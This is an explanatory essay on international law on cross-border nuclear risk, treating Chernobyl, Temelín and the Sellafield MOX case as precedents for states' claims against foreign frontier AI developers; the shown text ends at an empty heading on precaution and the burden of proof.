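# Neighbouring states' challenges to foreign nuclear plants as a precedent for AI risk claims

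## What rights does a state have against a dangerous plant across its border?

A nuclear plant can harm people in a country that had no part in approving it. Radioactive material travels by air and water, and many plants stand on a coast or near a border, yet only the government of the country where a plant stands, the source state, can license, inspect or shut it. An exposed state is one that could be harmed by an activity it does not control. International law gives an exposed state no general right to close a foreign plant, but it does give some right to information, consultation and reasonable care. Since the 1980s, exposed states have pressed for more through treaties, courts and political bargaining.

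### Three nuclear disputes

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried fallout over much of Europe. The Soviet government made no public announcement for more than two days, by which time monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. Governments downwind feared the lack of warning as well as the fallout, because they needed warning to decide when to keep people indoors or take milk off sale. Within months, states negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

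In October 2001 Britain authorised a plant at Sellafield, a nuclear site on the English shore of the Irish Sea, to make mixed oxide (MOX) reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), an order of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, records Ireland's fears of radioactive discharges into the sea, accidents, the shipping of radioactive material to and from the plant, and a terrorist attack on the plant or the ships. Ireland began an arbitration against Britain on 25 October. On 9 November it asked the Tribunal, a standing court, to order Britain to suspend the authorisation at once. Such an order, called a provisional measure, is binding and is made before a case is decided.

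Austria opposed the Czech nuclear plant at Temelín, which lies near the Austrian border and combines a Soviet reactor design with Western equipment, a mixture that its opponents distrusted. As the plant approached start-up in 2000, Austrian protesters blockaded border crossings and Austrian politicians threatened to hold up Czech entry into the European Union. The two heads of government negotiated a protocol at Melk, in Austria, on 12 December 2000. A member of the European Commission took part, as the *Working Paper Summarising the Outcome of the Expert Mission with Trilateral Participation* (2001) records. A further agreement followed in Brussels in November 2001.

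### The claim about AI, and two senses of "precedent"

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government may fear such a model even though the company building it operates in another country, under that country's laws. It could then claim to be in the same position as Ireland and Austria were, and demand the same things from the other country: notice, information, a part in judging the risk, and perhaps a halt. Whether the claim holds depends partly on the law and partly on how much pressure the government can apply.

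The answer also depends on what "precedent" means. To a lawyer, a precedent is a ruling that later tribunals follow. A judgment of the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, formally binds only the states in that case, but the Court does restate rules from its earlier opinions and judgments. *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons* (Brunnée and Schrijver, 2023) traces one rule on environmental harm from a 1996 advisory opinion through judgments in 1997, 2010 and 2015. Diplomats use the word more loosely, for a practice that other states can copy, such as a treaty clause or a joint team of experts. States can copy a practice without going to court, but the state where the risk originates needs some reason to agree.

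The three disputes differ in their value as precedent. Ireland's case produced a ruling that lawyers can cite, though only an interim one. The Temelín dispute produced agreements but no judgment between the two states, so it can serve only as an example of state practice to follow. The treaty adopted after Chernobyl binds only the states that joined it and covers only nuclear accidents, so applying its approach to AI would require a new treaty modelled on it.

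### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

A state may choose its own sources of energy. Austria and the Czech Republic never disagreed about that, and both accepted that a country has a legitimate interest in its neighbours' nuclear safety, according to the Czech government's *Parliamentary commission Temelín declares its mission completed* (2008). The law on dangerous plants is mostly an attempt to reconcile these two principles.

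Lawyers usually begin with *Trail Smelter*, a case about a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged land across the border in Washington State. In 1941 the arbitral tribunal held that Canada had to ensure the smelter operated in line with international law, and that the smelter must stop causing damage in Washington through its fumes. The International Court of Justice decided *Corfu Channel* in 1949, after British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. It held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states, and that Albania should have warned the ships.

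Under Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, which a UN conference adopted in 1972, states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources under their own environmental policies, and a responsibility to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states. Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration of 1992 repeats this almost word for word. These declarations are not binding by themselves, but in 1996 the International Court of Justice confirmed that the obligation regarding other states' environments is now part of general international law, which binds states without a treaty. Brunnée and Schrijver call this obligation the central rule of international environmental law.

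The two old cases differ from that of a reactor that has never failed, because the smelter had been giving off fumes for years and the mines were already in the water. A state next to a new reactor complains of something that may never happen. The International Law Commission (2001), a body of jurists that drafts international law for the UN, dealt with this by defining risk as the combination of probability and magnitude. A low probability of disastrous harm therefore counts, as does a high probability of harm that is merely significant. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious or substantial. A source state cannot excuse itself by failing to notice a danger, because the test is whether a properly informed observer recognised the risk or ought to have done so.

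The duty is one of due diligence, which means taking reasonable care in proportion to the risk. A state does not have to guarantee the result, so it is not answerable for every accident. The International Law Commission compares this standard to the care of a good government, one with the laws, money and officials to control and monitor hazardous activities. An ultra-hazardous activity calls for much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement. The care must also keep up with technology, so a procedure that was reasonable when a plant opened may not be later. Rich states must take more care than poor ones, but every state must show a minimum of vigilance.

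A state cannot use its own weak laws as an excuse for failing to prevent harm to another state. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, the United States complained that Britain had let the Confederacy obtain warships from British yards. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal leaned towards the American view that more serious matters require more diligence, and it criticised Britain for overlooking its obligation to amend inadequate laws. The same reasoning applies to the regulation of private industry. After the Sandoz chemical company polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged to Germany that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry with due diligence.

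Under the precautionary principle, which appears as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, lack of full scientific certainty is also no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Some lawyers would also require the source state to prove that an activity is safe. Ireland asked for something close to this in its main claim, which sought to block the MOX plant until it had been shown that the plant would not deliberately discharge radioactive material into the Irish Sea.

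### The procedure in the 2001 draft articles

Officials considering an application to build a reactor near a border also need a procedure, which the International Law Commission set out in its 19 draft articles on prevention. It adopted them in 2001, the year Ireland went to court.

The builder needs prior authorisation from its government, as does an existing operator planning a major change (article 6). The government must also review the licences of older plants. It must base any decision on an assessment of the harm the activity could do abroad (article 7). This includes any environmental impact assessment, which is a study of an activity's likely effects made before it is authorised. National law determines who carries out the assessment and most of its content. Normally the operator does the work and a government-appointed authority checks it, so the first assessment of the danger to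 the exposed state comes from the plant's own country.

If the assessment shows a risk of significant cross-border harm, the source state must notify the exposed state and give it the technical information behind the finding, including both the analysis and the raw data (article 8). It must then wait up to six months for the exposed state's reply before making its decision. It may withhold national security information and industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can (article 14).

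Article 11 covers cases where the source state sends no notice because it sees no risk. The exposed state can ask it to reconsider, but must document its grounds; a vague apprehension is not enough. If the source state still sees no risk, it must give its reasons in writing and, on request, enter into consultations. During the consultations, the exposed state can ask for measures to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", for a suspension of the activity for a reasonable period. This temporary suspension is the closest the articles come to a stop order.

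Either state can call for consultations, before the licence or years into a plant's operation (article 9). Their aim is an equitable balance of interests, and article 10 lists what should go into the scales:

- the degree of risk, to people and to the environment, and the means of preventing or repairing the harm;
- the value of the activity to the source state, set against the potential harm abroad;
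- how far each side is ready to pay for prevention;
- whether the activity would still be viable with those costs, or could move elsewhere or give way to an alternative;
- the standards that the exposed state applies to comparable activities of its own.

The last factor would count against a complaining state that ran its own reactors carelessly. Austria runs no nuclear power stations, so this factor was unlikely to hurt its case. But the Commission gave no factor a fixed weight, so two governments could apply the list in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

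If the two states cannot agree, the source state may go ahead. It must take the exposed state's interests into account. The exposed state keeps whatever rights it has under other rules but cannot veto the project. The International Law Commission reasoned that requiring agreement would let an exposed state block any project by refusing. The International Court of Justice took the same view in the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010. Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina without first informing Argentina, which a 1975 treaty required it to do. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duty but not its duty to prevent harm (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). It held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy, and the mill kept operating.

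The articles are also not a treaty. The International Law Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them. A state cannot sue another merely for ignoring the six-month wait. It has to show that the rule is already part of general international law or appears in a treaty both states have joined, such as the 1991 Espoo Convention on cross-border impact assessment. The articles also cover only harm that arises through an activity's "physical consequences", a limit that matters a good deal for software.

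### Breach, damage and the need for a court

The articles deal with prevention because compensation often cannot undo the damage from an accident. The International Law Commission adds that knowledge of hazardous activities keeps growing and that investigators can trace causes better than before, so operators have less excuse for not acting in time.

Claims for compensation depend on a legal distinction between responsibility and liability. A state is responsible when it breaches an international obligation. A government that licenses a dangerous reactor without assessing the effects abroad may be in breach from that day, even if the reactor never fails. Liability concerns damage from a lawful activity, and it can arise even when everyone took proper care. If the regulators exercised due diligence and the core melts anyway, the state hosting the plant has not breached its duty of prevention,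 and farmers across the border will recover their losses only if a liability rule requires someone to pay.

States have found it hard to agree on liability rules for cross-border harm. Pemmaraju, who led the International Law Commission's drafting from 1997, describes an early proposal to hold the source state strictly liable. Critics objected that the activities were lawful, and later proposals made the operator strictly liable instead. After the gas disaster at an American-controlled chemical plant in Bhopal, India, developing countries also worried that a host government might have to answer for risks it had no real means of knowing about. The Commission eventually split the subject, finishing its articles on prevention in 2001 and its principles on the allocation of loss in 2006.

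Before an accident, an exposed state therefore has to argue that its neighbour has breached a legal obligation. Ireland did this in 2001, when it accused Britain of assessing the MOX plant inadequately, refusing to share information and failing to cooperate. It could make these claims without showing that the plant had leaked.

Ireland could also find somewhere to bring the accusation, which is not guaranteed. An international court can hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted the court's authority (consent to jurisdiction). States often consent in advance by joining a treaty that provides for courts or arbitration. Britain and Ireland were both parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but they had not chosen the same procedure for settling disputes under it. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted that in this situation the Convention treats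 both sides as having accepted arbitration. Because Ireland was relying on this Convention, it had to present its fears about a nuclear plant as a dispute about the sea.

The 2001 draft articles would not have given a neighbouring state a court in which to sue. Pemmaraju reports that many members of the Commission opposed compulsory settlement of disputes. Under article 19, one state can force another only to accept a fact-finding commission, whose report both must consider in good faith. Austria could not force even this over Temelín. The Melk agreement mentions no court or compulsory procedure, and Franz Leidenmühler, an international lawyer at the University of Linz, concluded that the Czech Republic could ignore a lawsuit, according to Archiweb's *MZV supported the approval of Temelín, rejected the Austrian protest*.

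## What did the Early Notification Convention give the states downwind of Chernobyl?

The governments downwind of Chernobyl negotiated the Early Notification Convention instead of suing the Soviet Union. It entitles them to a warning and to certain data if another reactor fails abroad. How useful this is depends on how much a warning would have helped them in April 1986.

### From the explosion to the Soviet announcement

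The reactor exploded at about 1:30 a.m. on Saturday 26 April, according to a report the Soviet leadership heard two days later. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) records that radiation began to rise on Sunday at some of the 25 measuring stations Sweden had kept since the years of atmospheric weapons tests. Officials began collecting the stations' readings systematically only on Monday, after an alarm at a Swedish power plant.

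That alarm went off just before 7 a.m. on 28 April, according to the Kyiv Post, when the first worker to arrive at the Forsmark plant, north of Stockholm, walked past a radiation monitor. Every colleague who followed set it off too. The obvious suspect was Forsmark itself, and the authorities evacuated 600 employees, as Christensen (1986) reported in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*. The Swedish institute's account gives the next few hours:

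- At about 10 a.m. the institute learned of the readings at Forsmark, and at 10:30 its emergency task force met. Soon afterwards a research centre 200 km down the coast reported abnormal levels as well.
- At 12:15 p.m. the news reached the National Defence Research Institute, which samples the air for traces of nuclear tests. Its scientists analysed a filter from Stockholm and found a mixture of radioactive substances that could only have come from a reactor accident.
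- By about 1 p.m. they had compared this with the wind data. The air had come from Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, which left five Soviet sites as candidates, Chernobyl among them.

Sweden needed about six hours to trace the fallout to the western Soviet Union, but it did not know which plant had failed. Jensen and Lindhe recall in *Monitoring the fallout* that suspicion fell first on Ignalina in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl is. A Swedish diplomat in Moscow telephoned three Soviet agencies, and all three told him they had no explanation, according to Schmemann's *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*. At 9 p.m., more than 67 hours after the explosion, Soviet television read out a four-sentence statement. It named the plant and admitted damage to a reactor, but left out when the accident had happened, how much radioactive material had escaped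 and whether more was escaping.

The Soviet leaders knew more than they announced. *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), a record of their meeting that day available in translation from the National Security Archive, shows that the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, told his colleagues the cloud had reached Vilnius the day before. Mikhail Gorbachev, the party leader, wanted an immediate statement. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion anyway. Andrei Gromyko suggested giving special information to friendly countries that bought Soviet reactors, and Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public should come first. The meeting resolved to publish an announcement in the press, but the record shows no proposal to warn Sweden or Finland.

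Some of the delay arose below the Soviet leadership. Ryzhkov said that Saturday's reports had been more or less calm, and that the leadership learned how bad things were only after senior officials flew to the site. A duty to notify other states would not have prevented this part of the delay, because a government cannot pass on information its officials have not yet reported.

The Otago Daily Times reported that the Soviet authorities refused on Tuesday to give the Swedish ambassador and other Western envoys any more information, although the Soviet embassy in Stockholm was asking Swedish experts how to put out a burning graphite reactor.

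### What the silence cost

The most urgent decisions concerned milk. When cows eat grass contaminated by fallout, radioactive iodine passes into their milk. It then collects in the thyroid glands of people who drink the milk, and children are most at risk. The amount of this iodine halves every eight days, so protective measures do the most good in the first weeks.

The Swedish institute set a limit of 10,000 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of iodine-131 per square metre of ground. It expected that level to produce about 2,000 becquerels per litre of milk. Where measurements exceeded the limit, farmers had to keep their cows indoors. Most dairy cows were still in their winter stalls, which helped keep even the high readings in dairy milk to about a tenth of the limit. The institute saw no need for iodine tablets or for keeping people indoors. Pharmacies still sold more tablets,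 and BTA, the Bulgarian news agency, carried a report of customers flooding pharmacies in Copenhagen.

So the silence probably did little harm to Swedes' health, but it left Sweden less time to prepare. The heaviest fallout came down in rain around the town of Gävle on Monday and early Tuesday, and a warning on Saturday would have given officials there two days. The silence also left the institute without the information or time to compare costs and benefits properly, so it relied on common sense and rules of thumb.

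Sweden was also unusually well equipped. It had air-sampling stations built to detect weapons tests, fighter jets that could carry filters under their wings, and a defence laboratory to analyse the samples. A country without such equipment would have depended much more on Moscow for information. Belgium, which the cloud reached at the beginning of May, later listed three problems: no organised exchange of information between countries, too little collaboration on food standards, and no common safety criteria for nuclear plants. Its statement is in a September 1986 record of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear energy. The new treaty dealt with the first problem, the exchange of information.

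Much of the damage would have happened even if Moscow had given a warning. Reindeer in northern Sweden feed on lichen, which absorbs caesium, a longer-lived substance in the fallout. Many of the reindeer slaughtered in the worst-affected areas contained more than 10,000 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, when the limit for food was 300.

### A treaty in five months

On the day of the alarm, the Swedish energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, said that whoever was responsible was breaking international agreements on warnings. Britain told its Moscow embassy to demand information and referred to IAEA requirements, according to the catalogue entry for a telegram in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Chernobyl* (2017). Both governments had a weaker legal case than this suggests, because the IAEA's guidelines on reporting accidents with effects across borders were not binding.

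Gorbachev took up the idea of a warning system in a television speech on 14 May. A week later the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to convene experts to draft agreements. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) recounts that delegates from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on two texts, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted both on 26 September. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once.

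The notification treaty needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and a state could consent by signing. Three did so on the first day, and the treaty entered into force thirty days later, on 27 October. Most countries with nuclear power plants said they would observe it voluntarily in the meantime. In a speech that appears in another IAEA record, Hungary's delegate said it was sad that governments had needed a major accident before they could agree.

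The Soviet Union could accept the treaty without opening a reactor to foreigners or changing a design, because the treaty applies only after an accident. Secrecy had also just failed, since Swedish filters had exposed the accident within hours of the alarm. *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev*, an undated letter to the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, put the number of accidents with radioactive releases worldwide at 152 and presented warning as a duty for every nuclear country. In it, Gorbachev also complained that others used accidents to increase tension between states, and he ended by calling for a ban on nuclear tests. By supporting the treaty, he could help write the rules and use a Soviet disgrace to argue for his disarmament policy.

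### Who decides whether an accident counts

The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces all 17 articles of the treaty. Article 1 covers reactors wherever they are, fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, and radioisotopes, including those that power spacecraft. An accident involving any of these triggers the duty to notify if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape, and if it has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

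The article sets no numerical threshold for "significance" and does not name anyone to judge whether an accident meets the test, so in practice the government that has had the accident judges first. Italy's expert objected to this during the drafting. Italy wanted states to report every significant release, whether or not it crossed a border. When that failed, it joined Austria and Switzerland in a compromise proposal, which other delegations opposed as going beyond the experts' mandate. The Italian expert argued that the duty to notify should stand until it was clear that an accident would not affect other states, and he refused to join the consensus on the treaty's scope.

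The difference matters most in the first hours, when nobody knows how much will escape or where the wind will carry it. Italy's rule would have required a government in doubt to report. Article 1 does include accidents that "may" affect another state, which ought to cover many doubtful cases, but a government that wants to wait can still decide that the release will stay small. Sweden's expert suggested that neighbours could agree on well-defined trigger levels. Article 9 provides for such agreements, and Britain and Ireland later made arrangements of their own.

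### What the source state must tell

Once an accident meets the test, Article 2 requires the source state to tell the IAEA and any states that are or may be affected "forthwith" what happened, when and where. It must then "promptly" supply the information those states need to limit the harm. It may do both directly or through the IAEA. Under Article 4, the IAEA must pass the first notice on to all parties and to its own member states.

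Article 5 specifies the information:

- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility involved;
- the known or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop;
- the quantity, composition and height of the release, as far as practicable;
- the weather and water conditions needed to forecast where it will go, and its predicted behaviour over time;
- the results of environmental monitoring;
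- the protective measures taken or planned outside the plant.

On 28 April, the Swedish task force had to work out for itself much of the information that the convention now requires a source state to supply. With that information, officials in Gävle could have compared the forecast path of the cloud with the forecast rain. But the source state need only supply the data "then available" to it, and it may provide information in confidence. During the drafting, France also maintained that every state implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger its national security.

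The treaty also depends on the honesty of the source state, where the accident happened. According to an analysis of declassified Soviet papers, published in *Izvestia* and reported by the Los Angeles Times (1992), officials prepared one version of Chernobyl for the East, another for the West and a third for the IAEA. Article 6 lets an affected state ask for further information or consultations, and the source state must respond promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable". The affected state has no right to send anyone to check the answer.

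Two practical clauses have fewer loopholes. Article 7 requires each party to name an authority and a contact point that other states can reach at any hour. Article 8 lets a party with no nuclear activities of its own ask the IAEA to study setting up a radiation monitoring system for it, if it borders a nuclear state outside the treaty. The drafters evidently expected that some exposed states would have to detect accidents themselves, as Sweden had done.

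### A court that states can refuse

Under Article 11, states in a dispute about the treaty must first consult each other. If they have not settled it within a year, either can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. In principle, an exposed state can therefore go to court if a notice comes late or not at all.

But the same article allows a state to opt out of both procedures when it joins. The Soviet Union and the United States did so, which meant an exposed state could not have used the clause against either. Algeria also opted out and declared that any such case needs the agreement of all the parties to the dispute, according to the list of reservations in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Uzbekistan opted out in 2025, according to *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty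 database. The year of waiting also makes the clause useless in an emergency, and the treaty has no penalty for a state that keeps silent.

### Why nuclear weapons stayed out

The list in Article 1 does not mention nuclear weapons, and whether to include them was the hardest point in the negotiations. Iran proposed naming weapons and weapons tests, and Sweden also wanted a clear obligation on both. The American expert had instructions to oppose any explicit or implicit reference to weapons for national security reasons. He also argued that weapons accidents did not endanger the public enough to need detailed rules.

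Late in the talks, the chairman, a Dutch ambassador, proposed a compromise that became Article 3. Under it, states "may notify" others of accidents outside Article 1. The United States accepted this because it created no obligation. Sweden accepted it with "the greatest reluctance". The American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts indicated that their governments would report weapons accidents with effects abroad. At the September conference, Moscow repeated in the IAEA's *Programme for Establishing an International Regime* (1986) its promise to report accidents involving weapons and tests, and called on other states to do the same.

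These were statements of policy, which a later government could drop without breaching the treaty. The exception does not extend to military reactors. "Any nuclear reactor wherever located" is wide enough to cover the one in a submarine, even though a warhead on the same vessel is exempt.

### The record since 1986

The treaty now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Four are international organisations and 132 are states, including Russia, Ukraine, the United States, China and the other large producers of nuclear power. North Korea took part in the drafting but is not listed as a party.

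The convention's biggest test came on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japan reported the emergency to the IAEA the same day, and the IAEA passed information to other governments as the accident developed. Those governments did not have to detect the accident themselves, as Sweden had detected Chernobyl from radioactivity on a filter. In April, the operator released thousands of tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the Pacific to make room for more contaminated water. South Korea complained that it had received no warning. Japan considered that the release would not significantly affect other countries and so did not fall under the convention. It was applying the test in Article 1 to its own conduct, as Italy had feared states would.

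The system worked much worse in the autumn of 2017. Monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that comes from spent reactor fuel, but no government reported an accident. When the IAEA asked its members for measurements, none identified an event on its territory that could explain the readings. French experts calculated that the cloud had probably started between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's weather service had found raised levels near Mayak, a fuel reprocessing complex in the southern Urals, but the state nuclear company Rosatom denied any accident there. In 2019, an international team led by Olivier Masson, a French radiation scientist, concluded that Mayak was the most likely source.

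Even if that is right, Russia did not necessarily breach the convention. The concentrations over Europe were far too low to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that the release had no "radiological safety significance" for anyone else. European governments could show that a release had happened, and roughly where, but they could not make Russia explain it.

States now send their reports through a protected IAEA website called the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre staffs the system around the clock. It checks reports with the national contact point, distributes them and offers help. Since Fukushima, IAEA members have also expected the agency to give its own assessment of how an emergency may develop. The centre can ask a government about a rumour or an unusual reading, but it cannot compel a reply.

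### Safety standards came later, and without inspectors

In his letter to Blix, Gorbachev had called not only for notification but also for IAEA safety recommendations and for stronger national and, "where appropriate", international verification that states were following them. None of this entered the 1986 treaty, which sets no standard for building or running a reactor and gives no right of inspection. A government can run a dangerous plant for decades and still comply fully, provided that it promptly reports an accident.

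States partly filled the gap with the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect on 24 October 1996. It requires each party to have an independent regulator, assess the safety of its plants and prepare for emergencies. It also requires procedures for consulting nearby parties that a proposed plant is likely to affect, and for giving them, on request, enough information to make their own assessment. The parties report on their own performance and question one another about the reports at meetings normally held every three years.

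This peer review lets an exposed state regularly ask its neighbour awkward questions. It relies on embarrassment and professional pride, because the convention has no inspectors or sanctions. Austria took the convention seriously enough to object to a reservation by Ukraine, which it thought jeopardised the treaty's purpose (Overheid.nl, *Convention on Nuclear Safety*). The convention covers only civil nuclear power plants on land, so it would not have helped Ireland challenge a fuel factory such as the one at Sellafield.

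### Why no state claimed damages

No government brought a claim against the Soviet Union for Chernobyl, although farmers and reindeer herders abroad had lost income and several governments compensated their own citizens. The Early Notification Convention could not help them, since it was adopted after the accident and has no rule on compensation. The two main treaties on nuclear liability did not help because the Soviet Union had not joined them. It had not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice either, so a claimant had no obvious court.

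A claim would also have been difficult on the merits. The failure to warn was the easiest breach to argue, because *Corfu Channel* had already established a duty to warn. But the Soviet Union's silence caused little of the loss in Sweden. Most of it came from the fallout, and to recover compensation for that, Sweden would have had to show that the Soviet Union had not taken proper care over the reactor, using evidence that was mostly in Soviet hands.

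A claimant would also have had to defend its own precautions. Much of the financial loss came from limits on grazing and food, which governments set themselves and which differed between countries. Jensen and Lindhe, who worked at the Swedish institute, described its early grazing limit for caesium as very conservative, with "more than ample margin". In September 1986, the Soviet Union proposed a treaty on state liability for nuclear damage across borders that would also cover damage from "unwarranted" protective measures, such as unjustified restrictions and the spreading of untrue information. Under that rule, a downwind state that banned too much food might have owed the Soviet Union money.

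The possible claimants also had political reasons not to sue. Many ran reactors of their own, and a ruling against the Soviet Union would have applied to any later accident at those reactors. They wanted Soviet cooperation on reactor safety, which a lawsuit could have put at risk.

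## Why could Ireland not get the Sellafield MOX plant stopped?

Ireland sued Britain over the MOX plant before the plant had begun working with plutonium, whereas no government had sued the Soviet Union over Chernobyl. Ireland asked for interim restrictions on the plant in November 2001 and again in June 2003. Both times the judges refused, because they did not find that the plant urgently threatened serious harm or Ireland's rights. A question of European law then held up the case until Ireland withdrew it, so no tribunal ever decided whether the plant complied with the law of the sea.

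### What Ireland feared and how Britain answered

The MOX plant's main supplier would be an older plant at Sellafield, the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), which recovered plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel. The state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) ran both plants, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom), Order N° 3* (2003). The MOX plant's liquid waste would come from secondary work such as cleaning. Britain authorised the plant on 3 October 2001 and planned to start commissioning it on about 20 December.

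Ireland's attorney general, Michael McDowell, put his government's case to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg on 19 November. He said that the Irish Sea was among the most radioactively polluted in the world and that most of the pollution came from Sellafield, as ITLOS's *Minutes of Public Sittings* (2001) record. He argued that Ireland would bear the risks of the new plant and get no benefit from it. Britain had authorised the plant three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and Ireland accused it of failing to assess the danger of a terrorist attack properly or prepare a full plan to deal with one.

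McDowell also complained that Britain had ignored Ireland for years. In 1994 Ireland criticised BNFL's 1993 environmental statement on the plant, and from 1999 it argued that the statement was out of date. He said that Britain answered neither complaint and first responded in substance the day before Ireland began the arbitration. Ireland still did not know how long the plant would run, what it would discharge or how many shipments it would need. McDowell also objected that Britain had left out the £470 million construction cost when it assessed whether the plant was economically justified.

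Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, cited an estimate by the Environment Agency, the regulator for England, that the plant's discharges would give a radiation dose less than one millionth of the dose from natural background radiation (ITLOS 2001, transcript for 20 November). Britain argued that any risk of pollution was "infinitesimally small" and that the security risks of making MOX fuel were negligible, and it pointed to extensive precautions at Sellafield.

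The British estimate covered the MOX plant alone, whereas the pollution McDowell described came from Sellafield as a whole. Ireland connected the two by arguing that the MOX plant would bring more work to THORP, which would then discharge more. Ireland's case on pollution depended heavily on this argument, because the MOX plant's own discharges were so small.

### The test for an interim order

Ireland had started an arbitration, but the arbitral tribunal had not yet been formed. Article 290 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to order provisional measures in the meantime. ITLOS's order, *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), applied two conditions. The arbitral tribunal had to have prima facie jurisdiction, meaning that it appeared to have jurisdiction on a first look. The situation also had to be urgent, meaning that someone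 was likely to prejudice either side's rights or seriously harm the marine environment before the arbitral tribunal was formed.

One of Britain's two objections to jurisdiction was that the governments had not exchanged views on how to settle the dispute, a step the Convention requires. Ireland cited a letter of July 1999 in response, and ITLOS held that a state need not keep talking once it concludes that agreement cannot be reached.

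Britain's other objection mattered more in the end. Article 282 of the Convention gives priority to another binding procedure if the parties have agreed to use it for the same dispute. Britain argued that the main parts of the dispute fell under three other treaties with their own procedures: the European Community treaty, the Euratom treaty on nuclear energy, and the OSPAR Convention on the north-east Atlantic, under which Ireland had already brought a separate claim for information. ITLOS replied that each treaty creates its own rights and duties, even when the wording is identical, and that courts may interpret the same words differently in different treaties. Because Ireland was relying on the Law of the Sea Convention, ITLOS held that only that Convention's procedures were relevant.

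Judge Jesus (2001) thought the order read article 282 so narrowly that the article had no practical effect, although he agreed that it did not apply in this case. David Anderson, the British judge, also doubted the reasoning. But the ruling was provisional, and Ireland had met the first condition.

On 3 December 2001, the judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) found that "the urgency of the situation" did not require the measures Ireland wanted "in the short period" before the arbitrators who would hear the case took office. According to the ITLOS press release *Order in the MOX Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom)* (2001), the arbitrators were due to take office in early February 2002, so the judges had to consider about seven weeks of operation if British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) started the plant on 20 December.

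### Why seven weeks were not enough

The order gives no further reason for this finding, and several judges who agreed with the finding regretted the omission. The fullest explanation came from Thomas Mensah, a judge from Ghana who later presided over the arbitration. Mensah (2001), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Mensah*, pointed out that ITLOS could consider only whether irreparable damage to Ireland's rights, or serious harm to the sea, might arise before the arbitrators took over, not whether the plant might cause damage at some time in its life. The full effects did not have to appear by then, but the evidence did not show that commissioning the plant would by itself start such harm. He stressed that this was not a finding that the plant was safe.

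Ireland argued that starting up the plant would be close to irreversible, because once plutonium had entered it, adding no more would not restore the earlier position, and some discharges would follow. Britain replied that it could undo the commissioning, though decommissioning would cause the operator technical and financial difficulties. Mensah thought this made the start-up riskier for Britain than for Ireland, because the arbitrators could later order Britain to decommission the plant or restart the approval process.

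That reasoning works less well for radioactive material already in the sea, which nobody can recover, than for a building, which its owner can clean and close at a cost. But on the British figures, only a tiny amount of material was likely to reach the sea in seven weeks, and Ireland had no figure of its own for those weeks that persuaded the judges. The plant was also more than 100 miles from Ireland, as Anderson noted.

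ITLOS did not say how it would treat a small chance of a disaster in the same period. The order records Ireland's warnings about accidents and terrorist attacks, and Britain's position that the security risk was negligible at most, but it makes no separate finding on either danger. It also leaves open whether the International Law Commission's definition of risk, which includes the magnitude of harm as well as its probability, would have helped Ireland show urgency.

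British promises settled Ireland's request about shipping. Ireland had asked ITLOS for an order against all movements linked to the plant through British waters, which might have obliged Britain to stop foreign ships that had a right of passage. At the hearing on 20 November, Britain said that commissioning the plant would cause no additional sea transport of radioactive material to or from Sellafield. It would export no MOX fuel until summer 2002, which it then clarified meant October, and in that period THORP would import no spent fuel under contracts for conversion at the MOX plant. ITLOS put these assurances on record. They gave Ireland much of the practical benefit of an order for a few months, and the judges did not have to address the problem of foreign ships' right of passage.

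### Did precaution shift the burden of proof?

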